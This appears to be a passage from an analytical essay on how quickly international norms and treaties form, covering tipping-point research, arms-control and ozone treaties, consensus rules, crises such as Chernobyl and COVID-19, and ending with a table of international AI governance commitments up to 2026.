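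States also differ in how much their adoption of a norm matters. Finnemore and Sikkink's rule of thumb is that a norm rarely tips before a third of states adopt it, but they acknowledge that nobody has explained why tipping happens or how to predict it. They call a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without that state's support. France and Britain were critical to the landmine ban because they produced landmines, while a country that neither made nor used them was not. The French and British decision to support the ban in mid-1997 may have helped set off the cascade of adoption by other states. A state can also be critical because of its moral standing, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela.

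A government may be waiting for a particular rival to join, which a simple count of signatories doesn't capture. If Russia will give up a weapon only when the United States does, signatures from 150 other countries won't change its decision.

### The experiment behind the 25% figure

In experiments with small groups, researchers can vary how many people support a norm, which they can't do in a treaty campaign. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired people at random and showed each pair the same picture of a face. Both players typed a name for the face, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they didn't. Players saw only their own pair's choices, yet every group soon settled on a single name.

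The researchers then added confederates who used a new name whatever anyone else did. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of the population, an average of 6% of the ordinary players ended up using the new name. In the five groups at or above 25%, most ordinary players adopted it. The largest minority that failed made up 21% of its group. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had just one more confederate than the one that failed.

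A simplified calculation shows why a small increase can matter so much. Suppose a player remembers the last twelve rounds and uses whichever name was more common. If 15% of partners use the new name, the player has about a 0.07% chance of remembering it as the majority. If 25% use it, the chance is about 1.4%, roughly twenty times higher. Each player who switches then makes the new name more common for everyone else.

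Earlier theories had put the critical share anywhere from 10% to 40%, and Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal value. In their model, the critical share depends on how much people remember. There are also good reasons not to apply the experiment directly to states, which makes it hard to connect the 25% figure with Finnemore and Sikkink's one third.

The experiment by Centola and colleagues is good evidence that a committed minority can overturn a convention, but it doesn't show how many states a campaign needs. The players had no reason to prefer one name to another, whereas an army may have a strong preference for keeping its mines. Everyone in a group was equally likely to meet everyone else, according to the supplementary materials, and no player was more powerful than another. Governments deal mostly with neighbours, allies and rivals, and they can see which states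 have joined a treaty before deciding whether to join. The committed minority also never wavered, while a government that champions a treaty may lose the next election.

### Rules from above and habits from below

Andrea Baronchelli, a mathematician who worked on the experiment, also studied how authorities affect norm change. *The Dynamics of Norm Change in the Cultural Evolution of Language* (Amato, Lacasa, Baronchelli and colleagues, 2018) traced 2,541 changes in Spanish and English usage through about five million texts from 1800 to 2008. Formal institutions ordered some of the changes, as when the Royal Spanish Academy replaced *quando* with *cuando*. Informal authorities, such as Noah Webster's dictionaries, encouraged others. The rest spread without an authority behind them.

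The model assumes that each year some writers follow the authority, others copy the current mix of usage, and a few never change. When fitted to the data, it has about 20% of the writers who can change following the Academy in a given year, but only 2% following the dictionaries. At those rates, the gap between the new spelling's current share of uses and its final share halves in about three years under the Academy and about thirty under the dictionaries. Without an authority, one Spanish verb ending took two centuries to rise from about a fifth of uses to four-fifths.

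These figures are for norms that almost nobody had a reason to resist, so they show how much time an authority can save when the main problem is coordination. Few international bodies have the Academy's power. The UN Security Council can bind every UN member, but any of its five permanent members can veto a decision. Most treaties fall between the two kinds of change, because governments have to agree to create the authority that they will then obey.

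### Four treaties with a fast finish

Four treaties are often good examples of speed, though in each case years of slower work came before the final talks.

| Treaty | Slow phase | Fast phase |
|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | About 9 years, from Western proposals in August 1957 to rival drafts in June 1966 | 6 months, to an agreed text in December 1966 |
| Montreal Protocol | Over 5 years, from the start of UN work in 1981 to talks on a protocol in December 1986 | 9 months, to signature in September 1987 |
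| Blinding-laser protocol | About 9 years, from the Swedish and Swiss initiative in 1986 to the Vienna conference in September 1995 | 3 weeks, to adoption in October 1995 |
| Landmine treaty | 4 years, from the start of the campaign in October 1992 to Canada's invitation in October 1996 | 11 months, to an agreed text in September 1997 |

#### Outer space

The Soviet Union at first refused to separate space from wider disarmament, including the removal of American bases near its borders. In September 1963 it said it was ready to ban nuclear weapons in orbit, and a month later the General Assembly unanimously called on states not to put them there. President Johnson called for a treaty in May 1966, and both superpowers submitted drafts on 16 June. The American draft covered only the Moon and other celestial bodies, but the United States agreed to the Soviet proposal to cover all of space. The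 UN space committee, which works by consensus, finished in time for the General Assembly to endorse the text in December. States began signing in January 1967, and the treaty entered into force that October.

Neither superpower gave up much when the Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit. A bomb in orbit passes over its target only at certain times, and it is harder to control and maintain than a missile in a silo. Missiles were therefore a good substitute, and the treaty did not ban them, even though they travel through space. It also permitted spy satellites.

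Lamberth and Scharre note that members of the Outer Space Treaty must let one another visit any facilities on the Moon, which was easy to concede when nobody had built any. Each side relied on its own tracking and intelligence to detect weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union soon tested a missile system that could send a warhead partway around the Earth. In November 1967 McNamara said this did not break the treaty, because the weapon would not complete an orbit.

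#### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. The United States had banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but European producers still had a large market for them and resisted strict limits. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 therefore committed governments to research and cooperation without limiting any chemical. Talks on limits began in December 1986. In September 1987, 24 states and the European Community signed the protocol, which would halve the use of the main CFCs within about a decade. It entered into force in January 1989.

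A few chemical companies stood to lose from limits on CFCs. DuPont, the largest, came out in favour of international limits in 1986. It had worked on substitutes, which would cost more than CFCs and so would sell only if governments made CFCs scarce. American companies also feared that the US government would regulate them while their European competitors remained unregulated.

The negotiators addressed the threshold problem in the protocol's text. It would bind nobody until at least eleven ratifying members accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption, so no government had to act before most of the critical ones did. Members would also restrict trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so staying out would become worse as membership grew. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply.

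The protocol also gave its members an authority similar to the Academy's. They must first try to reach consensus on tightening an existing limit, but if they fail, a qualified two-thirds majority can bind all members without a new round of ratification. Members moved the deadline for ending CFC production in rich countries to 2000 and then to 1996.

Members report their own production and trade, and no inspectors check the factories. But the chemicals mix into the atmosphere, where other countries can measure them. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had unexpectedly risen. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions then fell.

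#### Blinding lasers

After Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue of blinding laser weapons, the Red Cross brought together eye specialists, lawyers and military experts between 1989 and 1991. A conference to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm, opened in Vienna on 25 September 1995. The conference worked by consensus, and the United States, which had earlier opposed a ban, changed its policy only weeks before it opened. Delegates adopted the ban as a protocol to the treaty on 13 October, and it entered into force in July 1998.

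The protocol threatened only a few military laser programmes. A Chinese company had recently advertised a portable laser that could damage eyes, and the US Army cancelled a rifle-mounted laser that autumn. But no army depended on such weapons, and soldiers already had rifles. The protocol prohibits using or transferring lasers designed to blind people permanently, but not developing them, and it has no verification system. It also let armies keep lasers for measuring distance, guiding bombs and disabling optical equipment, even if these sometimes blinded someone by accident.

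#### Landmines

Delegates at the same Vienna conference tried to tighten the existing limits on mines and failed. They resumed in 1996 and agreed that May on rules that still allowed many anti-personnel mines. Canada then invited governments that favoured a complete ban to meet in Ottawa in October. At the end of that meeting, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by asking them to return in December 1997 to sign a treaty. Austria wrote the draft. Governments had to endorse the aim of a total ban before they could take a full part in the final negotiations, in Oslo in September 1997.

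The rules of the Oslo conference allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. The United States asked for several changes, including an exception for Korea, but the other states would not accept them, and the United States did not join. The conference adopted the treaty without a vote. States signed it that December, and it entered into force in March 1999.

Armies with long land borders had the most to lose. They could still use anti-vehicle mines and devices that a soldier sets off by hand. Nobody routinely inspects members' territory, but Lamberth and Scharre point out that members must be open about destroying their stocks. Members must also report every year, and campaigners publish their own findings.

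Petrova (2019), in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, argues that great-power opposition can help a norm take off, although we would ordinarily expect it to slow the norm down. She argues that both the landmine ban and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions began to cascade earlier than the usual theory predicts. In her account, smaller governments joined early because they wanted to be leaders and campaigners praised them for it. A middle-sized country gets more credit for leading when the United States and Russia aren't already doing so.

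Landmines also suited a campaign. Finnemore and Sikkink cite the argument that norms spread most easily when they protect innocent people from bodily harm and when the cause of the harm is obvious. A child who steps on a mine fits both conditions. The link between a spray can and a case of skin cancer takes much more explaining, so this argument cannot account for the speed of the Montreal Protocol.

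### Does consensus cause the delay?

Under consensus, a single objection can stop an agreement. If each of 100 governments independently has a 1% chance of blocking a text, the text will survive only 37% of the time. If the chance is 5%, it will survive less than 1% of the time, though it would almost certainly pass under a two-thirds vote. Real governments are less independent than this, since few like to object alone, but adding members to a consensus forum can still slow it down considerably.

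The Vienna conference is a useful natural experiment because the same delegates negotiated over both lasers and mines under the same consensus rule. They banned blinding lasers in three weeks but could not agree even on tighter limits for mines, which armies had stockpiled and built into their defences. The consensus rule was therefore not enough by itself to cause delay. It allowed the governments with the most to lose to delay an agreement, but none of them thought that worth doing over lasers. The talks on autonomous weapons have taken place under the same convention and rule.

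Moving a treaty out of a consensus forum may speed its adoption but still leave a holdout able to block it. In August 1996, India blocked the treaty to ban all nuclear tests in the Conference on Disarmament, a consensus body in Geneva. Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within weeks by 158 votes to 3. But the treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states, including India, ratify it.

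The landmine negotiators required any 40 ratifications, so no particular government could hold up the treaty. The Montreal Protocol's negotiators required ratification by the main consumers of ozone-depleting chemicals, but gave them good reasons to join. Majority voting saves time when an agreement is still worth having without the states that lose the vote. It would save very little time in negotiating a limit on two rivals' arsenals, because neither side can force the other to disarm by outvoting it.

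### How this compares with Lamberth and Scharre's account

Lamberth and Scharre argue that arms control succeeds or fails depending on how desirable and feasible it is. Governments weigh a weapon's military value against its horribleness, which includes cruelty, indiscriminate harm and the danger of upsetting a stable balance. An agreement is more feasible when its limits are clear, governments can obey them and check that others do, and few countries need to join.

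Lamberth and Scharre argue that a weapon's military value usually matters more than its horribleness. Nuclear weapons are far more terrible than chemical weapons, yet governments have banned only chemical weapons outright, because nuclear weapons are so much more useful politically. The space and laser agreements fit this account well. They also support the suggestion that it may be easier to ban a weapon before armies rely on it. Landmines fit less well, because armies already relied on them. That ban moved quickly because it could do some good even if the armies that relied on landmines most didn't join.

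Speed also depends a good deal on how many states are indispensable, because negotiations slow down when there are many. Two governments had to agree for the space treaty to work, and a handful of producers had to agree for the Montreal Protocol. The landmine treaty had many more members, but it did not depend on any particular one of them.

Lamberth and Scharre count verification as an important condition for success, though they recognise that some agreements work without formal inspections. None of the four quick treaties required regular inspections of factories or weapons stores, and the two main treaties on biological and chemical weapons suggest that this saved time. The biological treaty took about four years, from Britain's proposal for a separate treaty in 1968 to its opening for signature in 1972, partly because negotiators left out inspections. Negotiators of the chemical treaty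 wanted inspectors in military and civilian plants, and they took about twelve years from the start of their Geneva working group in 1980. But the lack of inspections also made the biological treaty easier to break in secret, as the Soviet Union did.

Speed can also produce bad wording. Lamberth and Scharre point out that the 1899 ban on gas shells technically allowed Germany to release gas from canisters at Ypres. The laser protocol avoids this kind of mistake by banning lasers by what they are designed to do, rather than by technical features that engineers might change. However, it is hard for an outsider to check what a laser was designed to do.

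Lamberth and Scharre try to explain whether arms control works, not how long it takes, so we shouldn't expect their criteria to account for every delay. They say less about voting rules, and substitutes come into their account only indirectly, by reducing the value of the weapon a government gives up. In the ozone case, substitutes also gave the largest producer a way to profit from the limits.

### Were they quick because they demanded little?

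A sceptic could say that these agreements were quick because they were shallow, in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's sense. The superpowers gave up orbital bombs they didn't need, and armies gave up blinding lasers they hadn't yet fielded widely. The landmine ban required a real sacrifice from some members, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. If the sceptic is right, we can learn very little from the quick cases about how fast governments would limit a technology they value.

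The Montreal Protocol is the best counterexample. The main producing countries joined, and within five years of signing they went from promising to halve their use of CFCs to setting a date for ending production. Its members accepted a modest limit first and tightened it as substitutes improved, so starting small helped them reach a much larger cut. But the case was unusually favourable. American officials estimated that the skin cancers avoided would be worth many times the cost of the cuts, even if the United States acted alone. In terms of the earlier games, restraint was close to being the best choice for the United States whatever other countries did.

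Campaigners can also argue that the landmine treaty achieved something without the great powers. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and many producers stopped making them. Even the United States, which never joined, largely stopped using and exporting mines for many years. But the treaty had the least effect where armies thought mines were essential, as the recent withdrawals by Russia's neighbours show.

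A better defence of early, undemanding limits is that they may become demanding later. The 1967 treaty banning nuclear weapons from orbit required almost no sacrifice at the time. Today armies depend heavily on satellites, and a nuclear explosion in space could disable many satellites at once. In 2024 the United States said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to attack satellites from orbit. Russia denied it, but that April it vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban. If the American claim is right, the treaty is now facing its first serious test.

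## What do states agree when a shock makes the matter urgent?

Governments sometimes accept a rule within weeks after resisting it for years, because a disaster has shown them the danger. Seventeen days after the attacks of September 2001, the UN Security Council gave every member state a list of binding orders. Shocks don't always lead to agreement so quickly. COVID-19 killed far more people, and the agreement that followed it had still not come into force in late 2026. The best-known theory of why shocks differ in their effects comes from research on American politics, and much of it also applies to relations between states.

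### Why windows open and close

In 1984 the American political scientist John Kingdon described policymaking as three "streams" that usually flow separately. In *Multiple streams analysis*, Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain them as the problems people are worried about, the solutions specialists have been working on, and the willingness of those in power to act. Policy changes a lot only when all three come together in a "window of opportunity", and most windows close before anyone uses them.

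In Kingdon's account, the solution often comes before the problem. Attention can shift in a day, but a workable proposal takes years because many people have to find its faults and bring its cost down. Advocates therefore prepare their proposals early and wait for an event that makes them relevant. Officials are also more likely to keep paying attention to a problem if they know a solution exists.

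Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible shock that draws attention to a problem and makes action politically possible for a time. Thomas Birkland later defined the term more strictly, and *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) uses his definition to study COVID-19. Under his definition, the event must be sudden and fairly rare, it must cause harm or signal possible harm, and the harm must fall on an identifiable place or group. Policymakers and the public must also learn of the event at almost the same time.

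Two Soviet nuclear accidents show why that last condition matters. In September 1957, a tank of nuclear waste exploded near Kyshtym in the Urals and contaminated a large area. The Soviet government hid the accident until 1989, and no international agreement followed. Two days after the Chernobyl explosion in April 1986, fallout set off alarms at a Swedish power station, and the Soviet government had to admit the accident that evening.

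A shock can also change how governments see their interests. A near-disaster may persuade two rivals that mutual restraint is worth more than being the only one with a weapon, which turns their prisoner's dilemma into a trust game. But the weapon hasn't changed, and it may seem more valuable again as the fear fades, which would restore the incentive to defect.

The chance to act after a shock passes partly because people realise what they would have to give up to solve the problem. The economist Anthony Downs described this in 1972 as a cycle in which alarm gives way to declining interest. Organised groups can speed up the decline. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that groups often respond to natural disasters and industrial accidents by trying to widen or contain the issue. After school shootings in the United States, rival groups promote competing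 accounts of the problem, so even intense attention seldom produces a law.

Birkland calls focusing events "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand which will matter. DeLeo and colleagues report that a single disaster tends not to open a window for policy change, and that windows open as experience of similar disasters accumulates. One exception is the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, which broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act the next year.

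The opportunity a shock creates is harder to use internationally than domestically. In Washington, a majority in Congress and a president can pass a law that binds its opponents, but most international bodies can't bind a state that refuses. A shock therefore has to make several governments willing to act at the same time and accept the same text.

### Seven shocks compared

The table shows the time from each shock to the adoption of a text, rounded to the nearest month except in the 2001 case. "Depth" again means how far an agreement makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. The ratings are rough.

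| Shock | First agreements | Months | Institution already in place | Depth of obligation | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, 6 August 1945 | UN Atomic Energy Commission, 24 January 1946 | 6 | The UN, three months old | None: a mandate to make proposals | No, dissolved in 1952 |
| Cuban missile crisis, ended 28 October 1962 | Hotline, 20 June 1963 | 8 | Disarmament talks in Geneva | Shallow | Yes |
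| | Limited Test Ban Treaty, 5 August 1963 | 9 | Test-ban talks, since 1958 | Moderate, binding | Yes |
| Chernobyl, 26 April 1986 | Conventions on early notification and on assistance, 26 September 1986 | 5 | International Atomic Energy Agency | Shallow, binding | Yes |
| Attacks on the United States, 11 September 2001 | Security Council Resolution 1373, 28 September 2001 | 17 days | Security Council | Deep, binding | Yes |
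| Collapse of Lehman Brothers, 15 September 2008 | Financial Stability Board, 2 April 2009 | 7 | Financial Stability Forum and G20 | Shallow, not binding | Yes |
| | Basel III bank rules, 12 September 2010 | 24 | Basel Committee | Deep, not binding | Mostly |
| WannaCry, 12 May 2017 | None that clearly resulted from it | – | UN expert group on cyber norms | – | – |
| COVID-19, global emergency declared 30 January 2020 | Amended health regulations, 1 June 2024 | 52 | World Health Organization | Moderate, binding | In force since September 2025 |
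| | Pandemic Agreement, 20 May 2025 | 64 | World Health Organization | Mostly general duties, binding once in force | Not yet in force |

The number of deaths doesn't explain how fast states responded. The Cuban missile crisis killed very few people, and the attacks of 2001 killed nearly 3,000. COVID-19 killed more than 7 million by the official count and produced the slowest response in the table.

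### From the Baruch Plan to Chernobyl

The UN General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, set up a commission on atomic energy. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had chosen as the American delegate, presented a plan to the commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear production, starting with the uranium mines. It would license harmless uses and carry out inspections, and no state could use a veto to escape punishment for a breach. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the controls were working.

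Five days later Andrei Gromyko presented a Soviet plan that reversed the order of Baruch's. States would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy those they had within three months, and the great powers would keep their veto. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its own programme while the United States still had the bomb, whereas Gromyko's would have required the United States to disarm before it could check that nobody else was building one.

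Nye says the Soviet Union refused because it did not want to be locked into technological inferiority. At the end of December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and it went no further. A less demanding plan might have failed too. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and he may not have been willing to accept any limit until he had a bomb.

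The Cuban missile crisis put the American and Soviet governments in the same danger and showed how badly they communicated. Washington took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's letters. In response, the two governments agreed in June 1963 to set up a hotline, a direct teletype link between their capitals. Neither side had to give anything up, and a modernised version of the link still exists.

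The test ban was harder to agree on. Negotiators had been discussing a ban since 1958 and disagreed mainly over inspections on Soviet territory. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven a year and Khrushchev would allow no more than three. When American, British and Soviet delegations met in Moscow that July, they left out underground tests, the only kind that seemed to require inspectors, and finished the treaty in ten days. Both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The crisis probably made the two leaders more willing to settle, but after five years of talks they already knew which tests to leave out.

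States reached agreement even faster after Chernobyl. In a televised speech on 14 May 1986, less than three weeks after the explosion, Mikhail Gorbachev called for an international warning system and a special conference of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Government experts met in Vienna on 21 July and had drafted two conventions by 15 August. The agency's members adopted both on 26 September.

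The convention on early notification requires a state to promptly warn others of an accident whose radiation might cross a border and harm them. This duty does not cover accidents involving nuclear weapons, although states may report them voluntarily. The convention on assistance requires a state that receives a request for help to say quickly whether it can provide any. Neither convention required a government to close a reactor, make one safer or let inspectors see it. One of Chernobyl's surviving reactors was running again in October. Governments did not adopt a binding treaty on reactor safety until 1994, and it relies on members reviewing one another's reports.

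*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London institute Chatham House, counts Chernobyl among the crises that produced durable international rules. It gives some of the credit to the IAEA, which provided a place to negotiate. The agency had also done some of the drafting in advance. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, it had published non-binding guidelines on mutual assistance and on sharing information about cross-border radioactive releases, the kind of ready-made solution that Kingdon described.

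The Baruch Plan and the Chernobyl conventions differed in almost every way that might matter, so we can't attribute the plan's failure to its depth alone. In 1946 the United States asked its rival to make most of the early concessions. In 1986 the country responsible for the accident asked for the conference, and promising to give warnings next time was an easy way to repair its reputation. But the test ban supports the view that depth matters, because the same governments that had failed to agree on inspections for five years settled within days once the treaty no longer needed them.

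### Banks and viruses

The financial crisis and the pandemic both spread around the world within weeks. Two months after Lehman Brothers failed, G20 leaders met in Washington and agreed on a plan of action. In April 2009, in London, they turned the Financial Stability Forum, a small group of regulators from mostly rich countries, into the Financial Stability Board, which included all the G20 members. Chatham House notes that both the G20 and the board remain central to monitoring the financial system almost twenty years later.

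The most demanding rules came from the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors founded in 1974. They concern capital, the money that a bank's owners lose before its depositors lose anything. Under the old rules, a bank with $100 billion of risk-adjusted assets needed at least $2 billion of the safest kind of capital. Basel III raised the minimum to $4.5 billion and added a buffer of $2.5 billion. The largest banks must hold more, in amounts that rise automatically as they become more important to the financial system.

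Neither the board nor the Basel Committee can make law. Their members agree on a standard and then write it into national rules, so the G20 did not need to negotiate a treaty or have parliaments ratify one. This also lets governments delay. Supervisors agreed on the last part of Basel III in December 2017, and Britain planned to apply most of it only in January 2027.

In some respects, governments were better prepared for a pandemic. The World Health Organization (WHO) had existed since 1948, and its members had accepted binding International Health Regulations in 2005. Governments still closed borders with little coordination and bought up vaccines for their own citizens. They did not agree to negotiate a new accord until December 2021, and they adopted it two years after WHO declared the emergency over.

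A lack of attention can't explain this delay. DeLeo and colleagues compared how outbreaks since 1995 affected coverage in the *New York Times* and entries in the Congressional Record, and COVID-19 had a clear effect on both. But the pandemic built up over weeks and lasted for years, unlike the sudden disasters in Birkland's theory. In its first year Congress passed laws on business loans, testing and other relief, but almost nothing meant to prevent the next pandemic. DeLeo and colleagues, writing in the middle of the crisis, expected bigger reforms once it eased, but by then public attention was fading too.

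The 2025 agreement leaves its most difficult bargain unsettled. WHO describes the agreement as legally binding, but The Star's *WHO delays pandemic treaty amid pathogen-sharing dispute* (2026) reports that it can't take effect without an annex on "pathogen access and benefit sharing". Countries where a new disease appears have the samples and genetic data that vaccine makers need, while the countries where those makers are based will have the vaccines. The annex is supposed to settle what each side owes the other. Once the annex is adopted, the agreement will still need sixty ratifications.

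*Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) describes how far apart governments still were in November 2026. The African countries insisted that neither half of the bargain could come at the expense of the other. They proposed that samples and data stay with countries or regions, and that manufacturers sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO before getting access. Pakistan, speaking for its region, responded to the common objection that companies can find genetic sequences anyway. It said that a sequence being available somewhere is not the same as timely and lawful access, and that countries will share quickly when they can see what they get in return.

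The talks had already missed one deadline, and in May 2026 the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, gave them another year (Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHA79*). A round in September also ended without consensus. Ramakrishnan (2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*) reports that a few delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. On 13 November governments said they still aimed to finish in time for the May 2027 assembly (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*).

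The negotiators already had a model. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples because it expected the resulting vaccines to go to other countries. In 2011 WHO's members adopted an influenza framework under which companies that receive samples promise vaccines or other help in return. Having this model wasn't enough, perhaps because extending it to every dangerous pathogen, known or unknown, makes the bargain much larger.

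The interests were also easier to reconcile in 2008. Safer banks in one country make banks in other countries safer, although each country's banks would like weaker rules for themselves. In the first year of vaccination, each dose sent abroad left one fewer at home. The G20 had about twenty members to satisfy, while WHO had 194. Part of the contrast also comes from comparing different kinds of agreement. The financial crisis produced no treaty, and the pandemic would look more productive if we counted voluntary arrangements, such as the fund for pandemic preparedness that governments set up at the World Bank in 2022.

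### Chatham House's conditions for success

Chatham House uses the 2008 financial crisis, WannaCry and COVID-19 to derive four conditions for a successful response to a crisis. The harm should fall on all the major powers alike. A capable institution should already exist. Governments should share an understanding of what went wrong, and someone should have enough authority to act without being blocked. It argues that the response to the financial crisis met all four conditions. The response to COVID-19 met few, because governments argued over the origin of the virus, expertise became politicised and WHO could not enforce anything.

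WannaCry is a less clear case. In May 2017 this program locked the files of more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and demanded payment to unlock them. It disrupted hospitals across Britain and cost the National Health Service £92 million. A researcher stopped its spread by registering an internet address that the program checked. Britain afterwards gave its central cyber authorities a larger role, but Chatham House finds that very little changed internationally, because no institution had jurisdiction.

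Wilkinson and colleagues nevertheless credit WannaCry with helping to clarify which attacks states consider unacceptable. The evidence for this is thin. Governments condemned the damage to hospitals, but the UN's voluntary norms had covered critical infrastructure since 2015. The UN expert group on cyber norms also broke down the month after the attack without agreeing on a text.

The four shocks that Chatham House did not use as case studies are a fairer test of its conditions.

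| Shock | Harm to all major powers? | Capable institution? | Shared understanding? | Concentrated authority? | Substantial agreement within a year? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima | No: only one power had the bomb | No: the UN was new | Partly: on the danger, not the remedy | No: Moscow had a veto | No |
| Cuban crisis | Yes, for both superpowers | Partly: talks but no agency | Yes | Yes: two leaders could settle it | Yes |
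| Chernobyl | No: mostly the Soviet Union and Europe | Yes | Not when experts drafted the texts | No: each state chose whether to join | Yes |
| September 2001 | No: mostly the United States | Yes | Mostly, on who was responsible | Yes | Yes |

Equal harm has the least support here, since it was missing from two of the three quick responses. A quick response may only require that the shock hurt a state that can get others to act, as the United States could in 2001, or that the duties be too light for the unharmed states to resist. Harm was not really equal in 2008 either. Canada had no major bank failure, and China's state-owned banks were never close to collapse, although its exports fell sharply.

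The Chernobyl case also raises doubts about whether states need a shared understanding of causes to reach an agreement. The experts finished drafting the conventions ten days before Soviet scientists came to Vienna to explain the accident. Those scientists mainly blamed the reactor's operators, and in 1992 the IAEA's advisers revised that account to put more weight on the reactor's design. The mistake did not harm the conventions, because a government can warn its neighbours of an accident without knowing why it happened, although a treaty on reactor design would have needed the right explanation.

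Having an existing institution seems to matter more, but this is hard to test because people tend to judge an institution's strength after seeing the result. WHO existed in 2020 and had binding rules, but Chatham House says it had already been weakened. That explanation is reasonable, but any institution's failure could be explained the same way. To predict the result, we would need to measure the institution's powers, staff and budget before the shock.

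There are also too few cases to show which of the four conditions is necessary, or how much difference each one makes. Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in sixteen ways, but the table of shocks contains only seven cases, and most of those are hard to classify as yes or no. The conditions are still a sensible list of things that help.

### What haste costs

Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that past crises often produced some kind of governance, but did not reliably produce good governance. Resolution 1373 is the clearest example of how speed can lead to overreach. It ordered every state to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' money, deny them refuge, and report to a new committee within ninety days. Many of the provisions on money came from a 1999 treaty that only four states had ratified. The Security Council's fifteen members made those duties binding on all 189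 UN members, with no end date.

The resolution also left terrorism undefined. The Council did not describe what it meant by terrorist acts until 2004, and by then many governments had passed laws with their own definitions. Some used these laws against political opponents and journalists. The Council reminded states in January 2003 that their measures against terrorism had to respect human rights. A slower negotiation might have dealt with both problems, but it might also have produced nothing, since governments had been arguing over a definition for decades.

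Chatham House points out that poorer economies hurt by the crisis had little influence on the new financial rules, because institutions dominated by rich countries wrote most of them. The Financial Stability Board later set up regional groups to consult non-members, but did not give them a vote. Negotiators agreed the rules quickly partly because they left many states out. WHO instead negotiated with everyone, including the countries that had waited longest for vaccines. Their experience in 2021 helps explain why those countries now want written guarantees before they share samples.

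Shallow duties can be a first step towards stronger ones or a missed chance to agree on them. DeLeo and colleagues note that many laws passed after disasters only give more money to existing programmes, and governments may do much the same with treaties. The test ban began modestly, as the Montreal Protocol did, but the superpowers kept testing underground for nearly thirty years. Unlike the protocol, the test ban had no procedure for tightening its limits by a vote, and governments that wanted new warheads had no substitute for testing.

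### Shocks that led to nothing

Lists of shocks like the one above leave out failures, just as lists of successful norms do, because people usually compile them by starting with an agreement and looking back for its cause. Suppose that forty serious shocks occur and five of them lead to an agreement within a year. A list compiled this way would show a shock before every agreement but omit the thirty-five shocks that didn't lead to one in that time.

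Chance can also make a shock look like a cause. If relevant shocks arrive at random, on average once every two years, about 39% of agreements will come within a year after one even if shocks have no effect. It would be better to choose shocks by their size and suddenness, as Birkland's idea of a potential focusing event allows, and only then find out what followed.

Shocks that led to little agreement are easy to find. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident frightened people around the world but produced only non-binding guidelines from the IAEA. In December 1984, a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, but governments took more than eight years to adopt a convention on preventing major industrial accidents, and few countries have ratified it.

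Biological weapons provide a particularly close comparison with Resolution 1373. By the summer of 2001, negotiators in Geneva had spent six years designing inspections for the treaty that bans these weapons, and had a full draft. The United States rejected it in July, arguing that inspectors wouldn't catch cheats but would expose the secrets of American companies and defence laboratories. That autumn somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The danger was now obvious, and states already had a draft and a forum for negotiating. But on 7 December, ten weeks after pushing Resolution 1373 through the Security Council, the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate. It was the last day of a conference to review the treaty, and delegates suspended the meeting for a year.

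## How far have international norms on AI come?

Governments started agreeing on texts about AI before any shock pushed them to, and nearly all of these texts are soft law. The table lists the main ones up to the summer of 2026. The Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi texts come from one series of summits on AI in general, and the A Coruña text comes from a separate series on military AI.

| Date | Commitment | Who accepted it | Legal force | Notable absentees |
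|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | OECD principles on trustworthy AI | 42 states at first, most of them rich | Not binding | China and Russia, which accepted a G20 version |
| November 2021 | UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | All 193 members at the time | Not binding | United States and Israel, then outside UNESCO |
| February 2023 | US-led declaration on military AI | Nearly 60 states by late 2024 | Not binding | China, Russia, India |
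| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 states and the EU | Not binding | Russia |
| May 2024 | Seoul ministerial statement | 27 states and the EU | Not binding | China, Russia |
| September 2024 | Council of Europe convention on AI (opened for signature) | United States, Britain, the EU and others | Binding on states that ratify, once in force | China, Russia, India |
| November 2024 | US–China statement on nuclear use | United States and China | Not binding | Russia |
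| February 2025 | Paris statement | About 60 states and organisations | Not binding | United States, Britain |
| August 2025 | UN scientific panel and yearly dialogue | General Assembly, without a vote | Creates bodies, not duties | None, though the US later voted against the panel's members |
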